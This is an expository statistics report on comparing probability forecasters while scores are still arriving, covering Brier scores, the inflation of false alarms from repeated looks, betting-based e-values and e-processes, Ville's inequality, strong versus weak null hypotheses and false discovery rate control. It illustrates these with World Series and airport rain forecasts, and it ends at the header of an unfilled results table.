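# Anytime-valid comparison of forecasters and false discovery rate control over many forecast tests

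## Scoring forecasts and the problem of looking early

Anytime-valid forecast comparison methods judge which of two forecasters is better while their scores are still coming in. Their error guarantee holds however often an analyst checks the results and for whatever reason the analyst stops. Anyone who tests many forecasters will find a few that look skilled by luck, and false discovery rate control aims to keep these to a small share of the forecasters judged skilled. Both approaches start from a way of scoring forecasts and from the ordinary significance test, whose error guarantee covers one look at one comparison.

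### Scores and score differences

A probability forecast is a number p between 0 and 1 that gives the chance of an event, such as a 70% chance of rain tomorrow. Unless p is 0 or 1, no single outcome can prove it wrong, so analysts score it. A scoring rule is a function S(p, y) that gives the forecast a number once the outcome y is known (y is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not). In this report, higher scores are better. The most familiar rule is the Brier score, 1 − (p − y)². A 70% rain forecast scores 1 − (0.7 − 1)² = 0.91 if it rains and 1 − 0.7² = 0.51 if it does not.

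The Brier score is proper, which means that honest forecasts have the best expected score. If the event has true probability r, a forecast of p has expected score 1 − r(1 − r) − (p − r)², which is largest at p = r. The absolute score, 1 − |p − y|, is not proper, although it looks just as sensible. A forecaster who believes the chance of rain is 70% expects an absolute score of 0.58 for saying 70% and 0.70 for saying 100%, so exaggerating raises the expected score. Under the Brier score, the same forecasts have expected scores of 0.79 and 0.70. The logarithmic score, y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p), is also proper, but it has no lower bound, which causes trouble for methods that need bounded scores. A forecaster who gives probability zero to an event that then happens scores minus infinity.

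To compare forecasters p and q, we subtract their scores on the same outcome. The observed score difference at step t is δ̂_t = S(p_t, y_t) − S(q_t, y_t), and Δ̂_t is its running average. *Comparing Sequential Forecasters* (Choe and Ramdas, 2023) lists published forecasts of whether the Washington Nationals would win each of the seven baseball games of the 2019 World Series. We can compute the Brier score differences from these forecasts and the game results. Forecaster p is FiveThirtyEight, a website that published statistical forecasts, and q is a set of betting odds converted to probabilities.

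| Game | FiveThirtyEight (p) | Betting odds (q) | Nationals won? | Score difference | Running average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.9% | 34.9% | Yes | +0.038 | +0.038 |
| 2 | 41.0% | 37.7% | Yes | +0.040 | +0.039 |
| 3 | 52.7% | 41.0% | No | −0.110 | −0.010 |
| 4 | 58.7% | 50.7% | No | −0.088 | −0.030 |
| 5 | 37.3% | 33.7% | No | −0.026 | −0.029 |
| 6 | 40.5% | 37.4% | Yes | +0.038 | −0.018 |
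| 7 | 48.5% | 43.1% | Yes | +0.059 | −0.007 |

After two games, FiveThirtyEight leads by 0.039 per game. After four games, the betting odds lead by 0.030, and by the end their lead has shrunk to 0.007. An analyst who could choose when to report could have named either one the better forecaster.

Separating skill from luck requires the expected score difference δ_t, which is the mean of δ̂_t given everything settled before the outcome, including the true probability r_t. For the Brier score, δ_t = (q_t − r_t)² − (p_t − r_t)², so p has the advantage exactly when p_t is closer than q_t to r_t. The noise in the event itself, r_t(1 − r_t), is the same for both forecasters and cancels. Lai, Gross and Shen (2011), in *Evaluating Probability Forecasts*, built their theory of forecast comparison on this kind of cancellation. Because of it, the observable δ̂_t is an unbiased estimate of a comparison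 against the truth, even though nobody observes r_t. The running average of the expected differences is Δ_t, and most methods for comparing two forecasters concern its sign or size.

The information set at time t is everything the forecasters or the analyst can see by then, including past forecasts, outcomes and injury reports. A forecast for game t may depend only on the information set at t − 1. A stopping time is a rule for when to stop that uses only what is known so far, such as stopping the first time the running average passes 0.03. Stopping at the game where the lead is largest all season doesn't qualify, because nobody can identify that game until the season is over. An analyst who keeps going until the result looks convincing is also following a stopping time, even if they never wrote the rule down.

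### One test, one look

*Comparing Predictive Accuracy, Twenty Years Later* (Diebold, 2012) gives an example with two sources of US inflation forecasts. A survey of professional forecasters has a mean squared error of 1.80, and forecasts extracted from inflation-indexed bonds have an error of 1.92. One source will nearly always have a lower error in a given sample, so the question is whether the survey is "truly superior or merely lucky".

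A significance test starts from a null hypothesis, the claim that the analyst tries to refute. Here the null is that the two sources have equal expected scores. The p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the one observed, if the null and the test's other assumptions hold. The analyst rejects the null when the p-value is at most α, usually 0.05. The false alarm rate is the probability of rejecting a true null, and it is at most α for one test at a planned sample size.

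Analysts often divide the average score difference by its standard error to get z. Under the null, z is roughly standard normal in large samples, so it falls outside ±1.96 about 5% of the time.

### Looking more than once

That 5% is the chance of finding z beyond 1.96 on one particular date. Someone who computes z every week and stops at the first significant value will reject if z is beyond 1.96 on any of those dates, which is more likely. With two equally spaced looks, the chance of rejecting is about 8.3%. This is lower than the 9.75% for two independent tests because the second look reuses all the data from the first, so the two z values tend to agree. The overlap slows the increase in this chance as looks are added, but doesn't limit how high it can go. For independent, identically distributed score differences with mean zero, the law of the iterated logarithm implies that z eventually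 passes 1.96, or any other fixed threshold, with probability one.

For a finite schedule of looks, one can estimate the false alarm rate by simulation. Patra and Jha (2026), in *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees*, a review of ten years of reform in statistical inference, simulated a trial of a reading app that had no effect. Pupils joined in pairs, one to each group, and their test scores followed a normal distribution with a known standard deviation. The simulated analyst computed z after every 10 pairs, up to 1,000 pairs, and declared an effect at the first value beyond 1.96. Over 20,000 such trials, the analyst had raised a false alarm in 19.5% by the tenth look and in 37.6% by the hundredth. A single test at the end gave a false alarm in 5.1%.

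The simulated data met every assumption of the single test, so the repeated looks alone account for the excess, and the simulation error is only about a third of a percentage point. As Patra and Jha stress, the 37.6% is specific to this schedule, and more looks or differently spaced ones would change it. The example uses pupils rather than forecasts, but the test takes a stream of paired differences that average zero under the null, and a stream of score differences has the same form. Real score differences can change in variance from one event to the next and can depend on one another, so the exact percentage will not carry over to forecasts, but repeated looks will still raise the false positive rate.

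Clinical trials have long used group-sequential designs as a partial remedy. These designs set stricter thresholds for a few planned looks at the data. In one common version, with a single look halfway through, the p-value threshold is about 0.005 at that look and about 0.048 at the end. The protection covers only the planned looks. Forecast scores often arrive daily with no natural last day, and people check them when they notice something unusual, so later work turned to e-processes, which are measures of evidence that stay valid at every stopping time.

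### Three tests for a fixed number of forecasts

Economists mostly use the 1995 Diebold–Mariano test. Its statistic is the z described above, the average score difference over n forecasts divided by a standard error that allows for correlation between successive differences. The analyst doesn't need to know how the forecasts were made, so the test works for surveys, market prices and expert judgment. But the score differences must be covariance stationary, meaning that their mean and variance stay constant and the covariance between any two depends only on how far apart in time they are. Lai and colleagues add that the normal limit needs further conditions that the original paper didn't state, for instance that dependence on the distant past dies away.

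Diebold grants that no economic series is exactly stationary but defends the assumption as a useful approximation. Shocks that hit both forecasters tend to cancel in the difference between their losses, and the analyst can plot the series and test it for trends and breaks. This defence is fair for two mature forecasting operations but weaker when one forecaster is still learning, because the mean difference then drifts. Harvey, Leybourne and Zu (2024), in *Testing for Equal Average Forecast Accuracy in Possibly Unstable Environments*, studied the case where the mean changes over time.

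The Giacomini–White test of 2006 has a more demanding null, which is that the expected score difference is zero at every step, given what was known when the forecasters made their forecasts. Suppose one forecaster does better in recessions and the other in expansions, and the average difference is zero. Anyone who knows the state of the economy can still predict which forecaster will do better next, so this null is false. The test statistic uses weighted sums of the score differences, with weights chosen to detect such patterns, and in large samples it follows a chi-squared distribution. The data no longer need to be stationary, but according to Lai and colleagues, they must satisfy conditions on their dependence and moments, and the forecasts must come from models that use a limited window of past data.

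Lai and colleagues estimate Δ_n, the average expected difference over the n forecasts made, and let the individual differences vary freely. Their statistic is √n(Δ̂_n − Δ_n)/s_n, which is approximately standard normal in large samples if s_n converges to a positive constant. The term s_n² is the average of c_i² r_i(1 − r_i), where c_i is the amount by which the score difference changes when the outcome flips from 0 to 1. The true probabilities r_i are unknown, but r_i(1 − r_i) is at most 1/4, so substituting 1/4 gives an interval that is, if anything, too wide.

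For the Brier score, the change c_i equals 2(p_i − q_i), so the upper bound on s_n is the root-mean-square gap between the two forecasts, and the 95% interval is Δ̂_n ± 1.96 × gap/√n. In the World Series table the gap is 0.062, which gives −0.007 ± 0.046. Seven games are far too few for a normal approximation, but the calculation does show that the noise is much larger than any running average in the table.

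All three tests take their cutoffs from the large-sample distribution of the statistic at a single sample size n. The cutoffs apply only if the analyst chooses n without regard to how the scores are turning out. An analyst who stops when the result looks good reports something close to the largest value of the statistic along its whole path, which has a different distribution.

Choe and Ramdas showed the effect of looking early by simulating an "optimist" and a "pessimist" whose forecasts were always equally far from the true probability. The expected difference was therefore zero at every step, and the assumptions of both the Diebold–Mariano and the Giacomini–White test held. Neither test rejected when run once, after 10,000 steps. Under continuous monitoring, the chance of at least one false alarm passed 5% after roughly 100 steps for Diebold–Mariano and roughly 1,000 for Giacomini–White,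 and was still rising for both when the simulation ended. The false alarm rate for the intervals of Lai and colleagues also exceeded 5%.

### Many comparisons at once

Lai and colleagues applied their intervals to rain forecasts that the US National Weather Service issued for Queens, New York, from June 2007 to March 2009, to estimate how much the Brier score worsens with each extra day of lead time. Forecasting two days ahead instead of one worsened the score by 0.021 ± 0.010. Going from four days to five worsened it by 0.010 ± 0.011, which is compatible with no worsening. The intervals excluded zero in four of six such comparisons. Each interval has a 5% chance of missing the true value, and the method does not limit errors across the six together.

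False alarms become more likely as the number of comparisons grows. Twenty tests of true null hypotheses at the 5% level produce one false alarm on average, and if the tests are independent, the chance of at least one is 64%. A forecasting tournament can easily have hundreds of entrants.

The false discovery proportion (FDP) is the share of rejected null hypotheses that are true. Suppose an analyst tests 200 forecasters against a benchmark and rejects the null "no better than the benchmark" for 20 of them, of whom 3 really are no better. The FDP is 3/20 = 0.15. If the analyst rejects nothing, the FDP is defined as zero. The analyst cannot compute the FDP without knowing which rejections are false, so statistical procedures instead control its expected value, the false discovery rate (FDR). An FDR of at most 5% limits the average FDP over many repetitions of the whole exercise, so a procedure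 that keeps the FDR below 5% could well have produced this list with 3 false discoveries in 20.

When every null is true, a single rejection makes the FDP equal to 1, so the FDR is the probability of rejecting anything. The two quantities differ once some forecasters are really better. Patra and Jha simulated 20 independent tests in which 3 effects were real. Testing each at the 5% level found 2.43 of the 3 on average, with an FDR of 21.8%. The Bonferroni correction, which divides α by the number of tests to limit the chance of even one false alarm, found only 1.27. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which targets the FDR, found 1.54 and kept the FDR at 4.2%. Controlling the FDR tolerates a few false discoveries in order to make more true ones, though the gain here is modest.

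Repeated looks and multiple comparisons also compound each other. Suppose an analyst monitors 20 forecasters who are all exactly as good as the benchmark, on a schedule that raises the false alarm rate for each to 0.376, as in Patra and Jha's trial. The expected number of false alarms is then 20 × 0.376, or about 7.5, compared with one if the analyst looked at each forecaster only once.

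## Evidence that stays valid whenever one stops

Even if the null is true, z eventually passes any fixed threshold, so an analyst who keeps looking needs a different measure of evidence. In an anytime-valid test, the analyst starts with 1 unit of imaginary money and bets against the null, without going into debt, at odds that are fair or worse if the null is true. If the null is true, the analyst has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20 units, however long they play and however they bet. Large winnings are therefore evidence that the null is false.

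### Betting against the null

Before each outcome, the analyst bets by assigning a nonnegative factor to each value the outcome could take. Under the null, the expected factor given the information available at t − 1 must be at most 1. When the outcome arrives, the analyst multiplies the capital by the matching factor, B_t. Starting from K_0 = 1, the capital after t steps is K_t = B_1 × B_2 × … × B_t. The analyst can bet cautiously by choosing factors close to 1.

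The analyst already knows K_{t−1} when placing the bet, so the expected capital after step t is K_{t−1} times the expected factor, which is at most K_{t−1}. A test supermartingale is any process that starts at 1, never goes below zero, and has an expected next value under the null that never exceeds its current value. If the two are always equal, the process is a test martingale. *Game-Theoretic Statistics and Safe Anytime-Valid Inference* (Ramdas, Grünwald and colleagues, 2022) explains that every test supermartingale is the capital of some bettor in a game of this kind.

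Suppose forecaster p gives an event a 70% chance every day and forecaster q gives it 50%. The Brier score difference is +0.16 if the event happens and −0.24 if it does not. The null is that p is no better than q on any day. One published bet against this null, which Choe and Ramdas attribute to Henzi and Ziegel, uses the factor 1 + λ × (score difference)/0.16, where 0.16 is the difference when the outcome favours p. With λ = 0.3, the factor is 1.3 if the event happens and 1 − 0.3 × 1.5 = 0.55 if it does not.

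If the event has probability r, the expected factor is 1.3r + 0.55(1 − r) = 0.55 + 0.75r. This equals 1 at r = 0.6, where both forecasts are equally far from the true probability. For smaller r, q is the better forecaster and the expected factor is below 1. The bet is therefore fair or unfavorable whenever the null is true. Here is how the capital moves over eight days.

| Day | Event? | Factor | Capital | Highest so far |
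|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | 1.30 | 1.30 | 1.30 |
| 2 | Yes | 1.30 | 1.69 | 1.69 |
| 3 | No | 0.55 | 0.93 | 1.69 |
| 4 | Yes | 1.30 | 1.21 | 1.69 |
| 5 | Yes | 1.30 | 1.57 | 1.69 |
| 6 | Yes | 1.30 | 2.04 | 2.04 |
| 7 | No | 0.55 | 1.12 | 2.04 |
| 8 | Yes | 1.30 | 1.46 | 2.04 |

By day 8, p's average daily score is 0.06 higher, but the capital has grown only to 1.46, which is very weak evidence. Even if the event happened every day from the start, the capital would take at least twelve days to reach 20. A different λ would change how fast evidence builds up, but the guarantee holds for any λ from 0 to 2/3, the range in which no factor is negative.

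### Ville's inequality

By Ville's inequality, if the null is true, the probability that a test supermartingale M ever reaches 1/α is at most α. The inequality comes from Jean Ville's 1939 thesis and has an elementary proof.

Let τ be the first time the capital M_t is at least 1/α, with τ = ∞ if that never happens. This is a stopping time, because anyone watching the capital can see when it reaches that level.

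Suppose the bettor quits at time τ or at a fixed finite horizon n, whichever comes first, and let X_n be the capital at that moment. At each step t the capital changes by M_t − M_{t−1} if the bettor is still playing, and by zero otherwise. Whether the bettor is still playing depends only on the information set at t − 1, and given that information, the expected change is at most zero. Adding up the n expected changes gives E[X_n] ≤ 1, so no rule for quitting gives the bettor an expected profit. This result is the optional stopping theorem for a finite horizon.

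Markov's inequality turns this bound on an expected value into a bound on a probability. For a nonnegative quantity X and any c > 0, E[X] ≥ c × P(X ≥ c), because X contributes at least c when X ≥ c and at least 0 otherwise. With X = X_n and c = 1/α, this gives P(X_n ≥ 1/α) ≤ α × E[X_n] ≤ α. Because the bettor quits at the crossing, X_n is at least 1/α exactly when the capital has crossed by time n, so P(τ ≤ n) ≤ α.

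The probability of crossing by time n is at most α for every n. As n grows, the event "crossed by time n" expands to the event "crossed at some time", and its probability rises to P(τ < ∞). So P(τ < ∞) is also at most α.

A test that rejects when the capital first reaches 20 thus has a false alarm rate of at most 5%, however many times one looks. The rate is usually a little lower because the capital tends to jump over the threshold instead of landing on it. Suppose r = 0.6 every day in the forecasting example, so that the game is fair. In the long run the capital either crosses 20 or shrinks toward zero, and the chance of crossing times the average capital at the crossing equals the starting capital of 1. The capital at the crossing is at least 20 and below 26, since it was below 20 the day before and grows by at most 30% a day. The chance of a false alarm is therefore between 3.8% (1/26)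 and 5%. Ramdas and colleagues consider this gap minor in practice.

### Nulls with many members

An e-value is a nonnegative statistic whose expected value is at most 1 under every distribution in the null. Ramdas and Wang (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing with E-values*, trace the idea back most of a century, although the name dates only from about 2020. By Markov's inequality, an e-value reaches 20 with probability at most 5% under the null. A bettor's capital at any stopping time is an e-value.

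The words "at any stopping time" matter because a sequence of separate e-values need not have this property. Suppose an analyst tosses a fair coin each day and records 2 for heads and 0 for tails. Each day's number has expected value 1, so it is an e-value, though a useless one. But if the analyst stops at the first heads, the reported number is always 2, so its expected value is 2 rather than 1.

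The null in the forecasting example is composite, which means it contains many distributions, since r can be any number up to 0.6 and can change from day to day. The same bet is fair or worse under all of them, so one capital process works for the whole null. Some nulls allow no useful bet of this kind. Suppose the null is that rain falls independently each day with the same unknown probability θ, and the analyst suspects that wet and dry days come in spells. The factors must satisfy θ × B(wet) + (1 − θ) × B(dry) ≤ 1 for every θ. Taking θ close to 1 shows that B(wet) can be at most 1, and taking θ close to 0 shows the same for B(dry), so the capital can never grow, however strong the pattern in the weather.

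The solution is to play a separate game against each θ on the same outcomes and count only the smallest capital. In each game, the capital can be a likelihood ratio, the probability of the data under a rival model divided by their probability under θ. This is a fair bet against θ because weighting the ratio by the probabilities under θ cancels the denominator and leaves the rival's probabilities, which sum to 1. Suppose the rival model gives the first day a 50% chance of rain and each later day a 90% chance of repeating the previous day's weather. After five wet days and then five dry ones, the rival probability is 0.5 × 0.9⁸ × 0.1, or about 0.0215. The best-fitting θ, 0.5, gives these ten days a probability of 0.5¹⁰, or about 0.00098. The smallest capital is therefore about 22, which is enough to reject at the 5% level. The rejection is valid because, whichever θ is true, the capital in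 the game against it is at least this large, and Ville's inequality applies to that game.

This smallest capital is an e-process. An e-process is a nonnegative process that, for each distribution in the null, never exceeds some test supermartingale for that distribution. Equivalently, its value at every stopping time is an e-value. An e-process need not be a supermartingale. For example, after the first five wet days the smallest capital is 0.33, and if θ is 0.5, its expected value a day later is 0.39. The smallest capital can therefore be expected to grow on some days under the null, but its expected value at any stopping time, computed from the start, is at most 1.

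Forecast comparison has the same difficulty when the null is about the running average of p's advantage. Under this null, p can still be better on some days, so a bet on those days can be favourable even though the null is true. Choe and Ramdas test this null with an exponential e-process.

### P-values and intervals

An e-process can fall as well as rise, as the table shows. Dividing 1 by its highest value so far gives p_t = 1/max(E_0, …, E_t), which never rises. This is an anytime-valid p-value, meaning that under the null, the probability that it ever drops to α or below is at most α. In the forecasting example, it is 1/2.04 = 0.49 after eight days. An analyst can compute it daily and stop when it is small enough, which would invalidate an ordinary p-value.

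The highest value so far is not an e-process, however. Over the first two days of the example with r = 0.6, the highest capital is 1.69 with probability 0.36 (two events), 1.3 with probability 0.24 (an event, then none) and 1 otherwise. Its expected value is therefore 1.32, while that of the actual capital after two days is 1.

Ramdas, Ruf and colleagues (2020) show in *Admissible anytime-valid sequential inference must rely on nonnegative martingales* that three guarantees are equivalent for an error such as a false rejection. They limit the chance of ever making the error, of making it at any stopping time, and of making it at a time picked in hindsight. An analyst whose capital crossed 20 in March and fell back by June may therefore still reject the null at the 5% level. The equivalence fails for expected values. An e-process has expected value at most 1 at every stopping time, but this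 bound need not hold at its peak, which is picked in hindsight and is not a stopping time.

The difference matters when analysts combine evidence. The product of e-values from independent studies is an e-value, and so is the average of any e-values for the same null, but neither result holds for the highest values reached so far. An analyst who wants to use a past peak must first shrink it. If p is an anytime-valid p-value, then 1/(2√p) is an e-process, so a peak of 100, which gives p = 0.01, becomes an e-value of 5. The e-value scale is much stricter than the p-value scale. Under this conversion, a p-value of 0.05 becomes an e-value of only 2.2, and an e-value of 20 requires a p-value of 1/1600.

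These tests also give intervals for an unknown mean. For each candidate value m, the analyst tests the null that the mean equals m, and at each time keeps the values for which the evidence against the null has not yet reached 1/α. The true mean is excluded only if its own test falsely rejects it, which happens with probability at most α over the whole future. The resulting sets form a confidence sequence, meaning that with probability at least 1 − α, all of these sets contain the true mean.

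For independent normal observations with known variance 1, this method gives a simple formula. Let S_t be the sum of the observations minus m. The process exp(λS_t − λ²t/2) is a test martingale for every bet size λ, and so is its average over different values of λ. Averaging with standard normal weights and applying Ville's inequality gives the interval

sample mean ± √[(1 + 1/t) × log((t + 1)/α²)/t].

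At α = 0.05, the anytime-valid interval has a half-width of 0.33 after 100 observations, compared with 0.20 for the ordinary 95% interval at a sample size fixed in advance. After 10,000 observations, the half-widths are 0.039 and 0.020. Protection against repeated looks therefore widens the interval by a factor of 1.7 at 100 observations and about 2 at 10,000. This factor keeps growing very slowly, roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of observations.

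An analyst can also turn a confidence sequence into a test by rejecting a hypothesis as soon as the sequence excludes every value compatible with it. Choe and Ramdas plot confidence sequences and e-processes for the same forecasters, with one e-process for each direction of the average score difference. Each direction gets half of the 5% error level, so the threshold is 2/0.05 = 40, and an e-process crosses it exactly when the confidence sequence moves entirely to one side of zero.

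### Why martingales are unavoidable

Ramdas, Ruf, Larsson and Koolen (2020) call an anytime-valid method inadmissible if another valid method is never worse and sometimes better. Their main result is that every admissible method relies on a nonnegative martingale, and so on a form of betting. For a null with a single distribution, they prove that an e-process is admissible exactly when it is a nonnegative martingale with initial expected value 1.

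An e-process E_t must be a martingale if no other valid e-process improves on it. To see why, let L_t be the highest expected value still attainable at time t by choosing when to stop. L_t is at least E_t, since stopping immediately is an option. It is also a supermartingale, because waiting can only remove options. Every supermartingale equals a martingale minus a process that starts at zero and never decreases, so the martingale for L_t is at least as large as L_t, and hence as E_t, at all times. This martingale is itself a valid e-process, so if no valid e-process improves on E_t, the two must be the same.

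For composite nulls, under a technical condition, Ramdas and colleagues show that every admissible e-process is the smallest of a family of martingales, one for each distribution in the null. Similar results hold for sequential tests and confidence sequences, while the result for p-values uses a related object that the paper calls a max-martingale. These theorems do not determine which martingale to use. For example, a bettor who never bets keeps a capital of 1 forever. This constant capital is a nonnegative martingale and therefore admissible, but it never leads to a rejection.

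### Do e-values measure evidence?

The error guarantee does not depend on how anyone interprets the capital, but many users also read an e-value of 50 as stronger evidence than one of 10. Chugg, Ramdas and Grünwald (2026), in *E-values as statistical evidence*, examined this reading against 21 criteria from different schools of statistics and compared e-values with p-values, likelihood ratios and Bayes factors. A Bayes factor is the probability of the data under the alternative divided by their probability under the null, with each probability averaged over a prior distribution for the unknown parameters. The table gives the paper's verdicts on six criteria.

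| Criterion | p-value | Bayes factor, subjective prior | e-process |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limits long-run error rates | Yes | No | Yes |
| Remains usable when data decide the stopping time | No | Yes, but without error rates | Yes |
| Same value means the same at any sample size | No | Yes | Yes |
| Works without a stated alternative | Yes | No | Yes |
| Combines under unknown dependence | Yes | No | Yes |
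| Does not depend on the analyst's choices | Partly | No | Partly |

No e-value met all 21 criteria, but each criterion was at least partly met by some e-value or e-process. Ramdas and Grünwald helped develop e-values, so they are not neutral judges. The paper also warns against using the number of criteria met as a score.

A Bayes factor, as in the first row, can look much like an e-value, and it always is one when the null is a single distribution. But suppose the null allows an event probability of 0.3 or 0.6, with equal prior weight, and the alternative is 0.7. The Bayes factor is then 0.7/0.45 = 1.56 if the event happens and 0.3/0.55 = 0.55 if it doesn't. Its expected value is 0.85 if the true probability is 0.3 and 1.15 if it is 0.6. These average to 1 over the prior, which is enough for a Bayesian who believes the prior. But if the true probability is 0.6, the bet favours the bettor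 even though the null is true, and repeating it many times will produce false alarms more often than the e-value bound permits.

Chugg and colleagues concede several objections. Different analysts can place different bets on the same data and get different e-values. P-values and Bayes factors also depend on such choices, but statisticians at least broadly agree that a good test for p-values has high power, the probability of rejecting a false null. The usual standard for e-values, fast growth of the expected logarithm of the capital, has less support and leads to several competing rules when the alternative is composite. Many e-values also violate the likelihood principle, which will matter to those who hold that data with proportional likelihoods carry the same evidence.

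A small e-value is generally not evidence for the null, because the analyst may have bet badly. With factors of 1.3 and 0.55, the capital shrinks to zero in the long run for any constant r below about 0.695, yet p is the better forecaster whenever r is above 0.6. The bet is a likelihood ratio between event probabilities of 0.78 and 0.6, so it does well only if r is closer to 0.78 than to 0.6. An analyst who saw the capital fall to 0.01 and declared q the better forecaster could easily be wrong.

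Koning (2026), in *Axioms for validity*, narrows the dispute between p-values and e-values to one property, whether a random choice between two invalid candidates can be valid. Suppose that, under the null, one p-value is uniform on the numbers from 0 to 0.01 and from 0.51 to 1, and another is uniform from 0.01 to 0.51. The first is at most 0.01 with probability 2%, and the second is at most 0.05 with probability 8%, so neither is valid. But if an analyst tosses a fair coin to decide which one to report, the reported number is uniform from 0 to 1, which makes it a valid p-value. This cannot happen with e-values, because if two candidates each have an expected value above 1 under the null, so does a random choice between them.

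Koning also shows that e-values, unlike p-values, let an analyst choose the significance level after seeing the data. An analyst who planned to test at 5% and then sees an e-value of 120 may report a rejection at 1%. The chance of a false rejection at the reported level can exceed that level, but the ratio of the chance to the level is at most 1 on average. Three axioms single out this standard. The disputed one requires that choosing between invalid procedures at random, such as by a coin toss, also be invalid. Someone who judges the whole procedure, including the toss, has no reason to accept that axiom, but someone who has seen the result of the toss knows that their p-value came from an invalid test.

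## Choosing the hypothesis: better every time or better on average

An error guarantee covers one particular null hypothesis, but "p is no better than q" can mean that p never has the advantage on any forecast, or that p's advantages never outweigh its disadvantages. When skill varies from day to day, the first hypothesis can be false while the second is true. Valid tests of the two hypotheses can then correctly give different verdicts on the same forecasts.

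### The strong null and the weak null

The strong null is that δ_t ≤ 0 at every step t, so p is no better than q on any single forecast. The weak null is that the running average Δ_t is at most zero at every t. The strong null implies the weak null, because the average of numbers that are at most zero is at most zero. The converse is false, because p can beat q on one forecast and still have Δ_t ≤ 0 if it did worse on earlier ones. The strong null is called strong because it asserts more, which also makes it easier to refute.

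Every distribution that satisfies the strong null also satisfies the weak null, so an e-process for the weak null is also valid for the strong null, but one for the strong null is not necessarily valid for the weak null.

Ehm and Krüger (2017), in *Forecast dominance testing via sign randomization*, had already distinguished being better at every step from being better on average, for a single sample size n. Choe and Ramdas require the average to stay at or below zero at every t, which suits an analyst who may stop at any time.

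### A bet against the strong null

Henzi and Ziegel (2022), in *Valid sequential inference on probability forecast performance*, constructed an e-process for the strong null when the outcome is a yes-or-no event. Once both forecasts are known, so are the two possible score differences. If the forecasts differ, one outcome favours p and gives a positive difference, and the other favours q and gives a negative one. Let ℓ_t be the size of the negative difference. With scores oriented so that higher is better, the factor by which the analyst multiplies the capital is

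B_t = 1 + λ_t × δ̂_t/ℓ_t.

The normalised difference δ̂_t/ℓ_t equals −1 whenever the outcome favours q, so the lowest possible factor is 1 − λ_t. The bet size λ_t must therefore be at most 1 to keep the capital from going negative. It must also be at least 0, because a negative λ_t would be a bet on q, which can be profitable under the null. An analyst can skip a day's bet by setting λ_t = 0. With λ_t = 1, the analyst stakes all the capital, and a single outcome that favours q leaves it at zero permanently.

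In the earlier example with forecasts of 70% and 50%, the possible loss ℓ_t is 0.24, and λ_t = 0.45 gives the same factors as before, 1.3 and 0.55. The same bet had λ = 0.3 in the earlier formula because that formula divided by the possible gain, 0.16, instead of the possible loss.

The bet size and ℓ_t are fixed before the outcome arrives, so the expected factor given the information available at t − 1 is 1 + λ_t × δ_t/ℓ_t. For any positive bet size, this is at most 1 exactly when δ_t ≤ 0. Under the strong null, δ_t ≤ 0 at every step, so the product of the factors is a test supermartingale and Ville's inequality applies.

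This argument needs no model of the outcomes. It holds even if wet days come in spells, the climate shifts, or the forecasters learn from their mistakes or copy each other. For the Brier score, the null requires only that each day's true probability be no closer to p_t than to q_t, whatever produced that probability. The analyst can also change λ_t daily in response to past results. By contrast, Henzi and Ziegel warn that a poor choice of variance estimator can invalidate the Diebold–Mariano test.

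Henzi and Ziegel also prove that, for a single forecast, every e-value whose expected value exceeds 1 whenever the null is false has this form. A bet on a yes-or-no event consists of two factors, one for each outcome. Their expected value must equal 1 at the probability where the two forecasters are equally good, so choosing one factor determines the other.

Clerico (2026), in *Sequential testing of conditionally constrained hypotheses*, proved a related result for whole sequences. Suppose the null requires the conditional mean of an observed quantity to lie in the same convex set at every step, for example that the conditional mean of a score difference never exceeds zero. Then for every e-process, some product of one-step bets, each linear in that quantity, is at least as large on every possible path. The more elaborate method of taking the smallest capital across many games, which the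 test of independent rainfall needed, therefore gains nothing here. Clerico's theorem assumes a constraint that is fixed over time, whereas the possible score differences change with each new pair of forecasts, so the theorem supports the product form but does not cover every forecast comparison.

### Better only on Sundays

Choe and Ramdas give an example in which rejecting the strong null would mislead most readers. Forecaster p is better than q by 0.1 every seventh day, say on Sundays, and worse by 1 on all other days. The strong null is false because of the Sundays. But the average over the first week is (0.1 − 6)/7, or about −0.84, and the running average never rises above that. So the weak null is true, and almost anyone would prefer q.

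Whether a test of the strong null rejects depends on how the analyst bets. Under the Brier score, a difference of −1 occurs only if q assigns probability 1 to the outcome that happens and p assigns it probability 0. With λ = 0.45 every day, each such day multiplies the capital by 0.55, and six of them reduce it to under 3% of what it was. An analyst who bets only on Sundays avoids these losses. Suppose that on Sundays p forecasts 70%, q forecasts 50% and the true probability is 85%, which gives p an expected advantage of 0.1. If the Sunday bet multiplies the capital by 1.3 when the event happens and by 0.55 when it doesn't, the capital typically grows by about 14% each Sunday and reaches 20 after about 23 weeks.

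This is a correct rejection of the strong null. But the same capital can't serve as evidence against the weak null, because the Sunday bets make it grow without limit even though the weak null is true.

An analyst who suspects that p is better on Sundays can report a clearer result by testing that claim. Henzi and Ziegel allow the null to cover only the steps that meet some condition, as long as the analyst knows at forecast time whether the condition holds. The factor is 1 at all other steps. Rejecting "p is no better than q on any Sunday" indicates when p is better, which rejecting the strong null does not.

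The order of the days also matters for the weak null. If the record began on a Sunday, the average after one day would be +0.1, so the weak null would be false even though the average would fall to −0.45 the next day. No test could detect such a brief violation, but the weak null is a claim about the average after every day, not just the last.

Arnold, Gavrilopoulos and colleagues (2024), in *Sequential model confidence sets*, give the reverse example of a forecaster that is ideal six days a week but slightly worse than some rivals on Sundays. Given enough data, a method that looks for forecasters at least as good as every rival at every step would discard this one, even though it has the best average performance at all times.

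### Rain forecasts at four airports

Henzi and Ziegel tested the strong null on precipitation forecasts for Brussels, Frankfurt, London Heathrow and Zurich airports, and Choe and Ramdas later tested the weak null on the same data. The records run from January 2007 to January 2017. The raw forecasts come from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts, which runs its weather model many times from slightly different starting conditions. The resulting set tends to be biased and have the wrong spread, so forecasters correct it statistically, a step called post-processing.

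The study compared three such methods:

- Isotonic distributional regression (IDR) assumes little more than that higher raw forecasts go with more rain.
- Heteroscedastic censored logistic regression (HCLR) assumes a particular distribution for the amount of rain and lets its spread depend on how much the model runs disagree.
- HCLR_ is the same model without that adjustment to the spread.

Dropping days with missing values left 3,406 observations for Brussels, 3,617 for Frankfurt, 2,256 for London and 3,241 for Zurich. Henzi and Ziegel fitted the methods on half of each record and compared them on the other half. The table covers one-day-ahead forecasts. The average advantage is the difference between the published mean Brier scores, and each e-value measures the evidence against the null hypothesis that the first method is no better than the second.

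| Airport | Days compared | Methods | Average advantage | E-value, strong null | E-value, weak null |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
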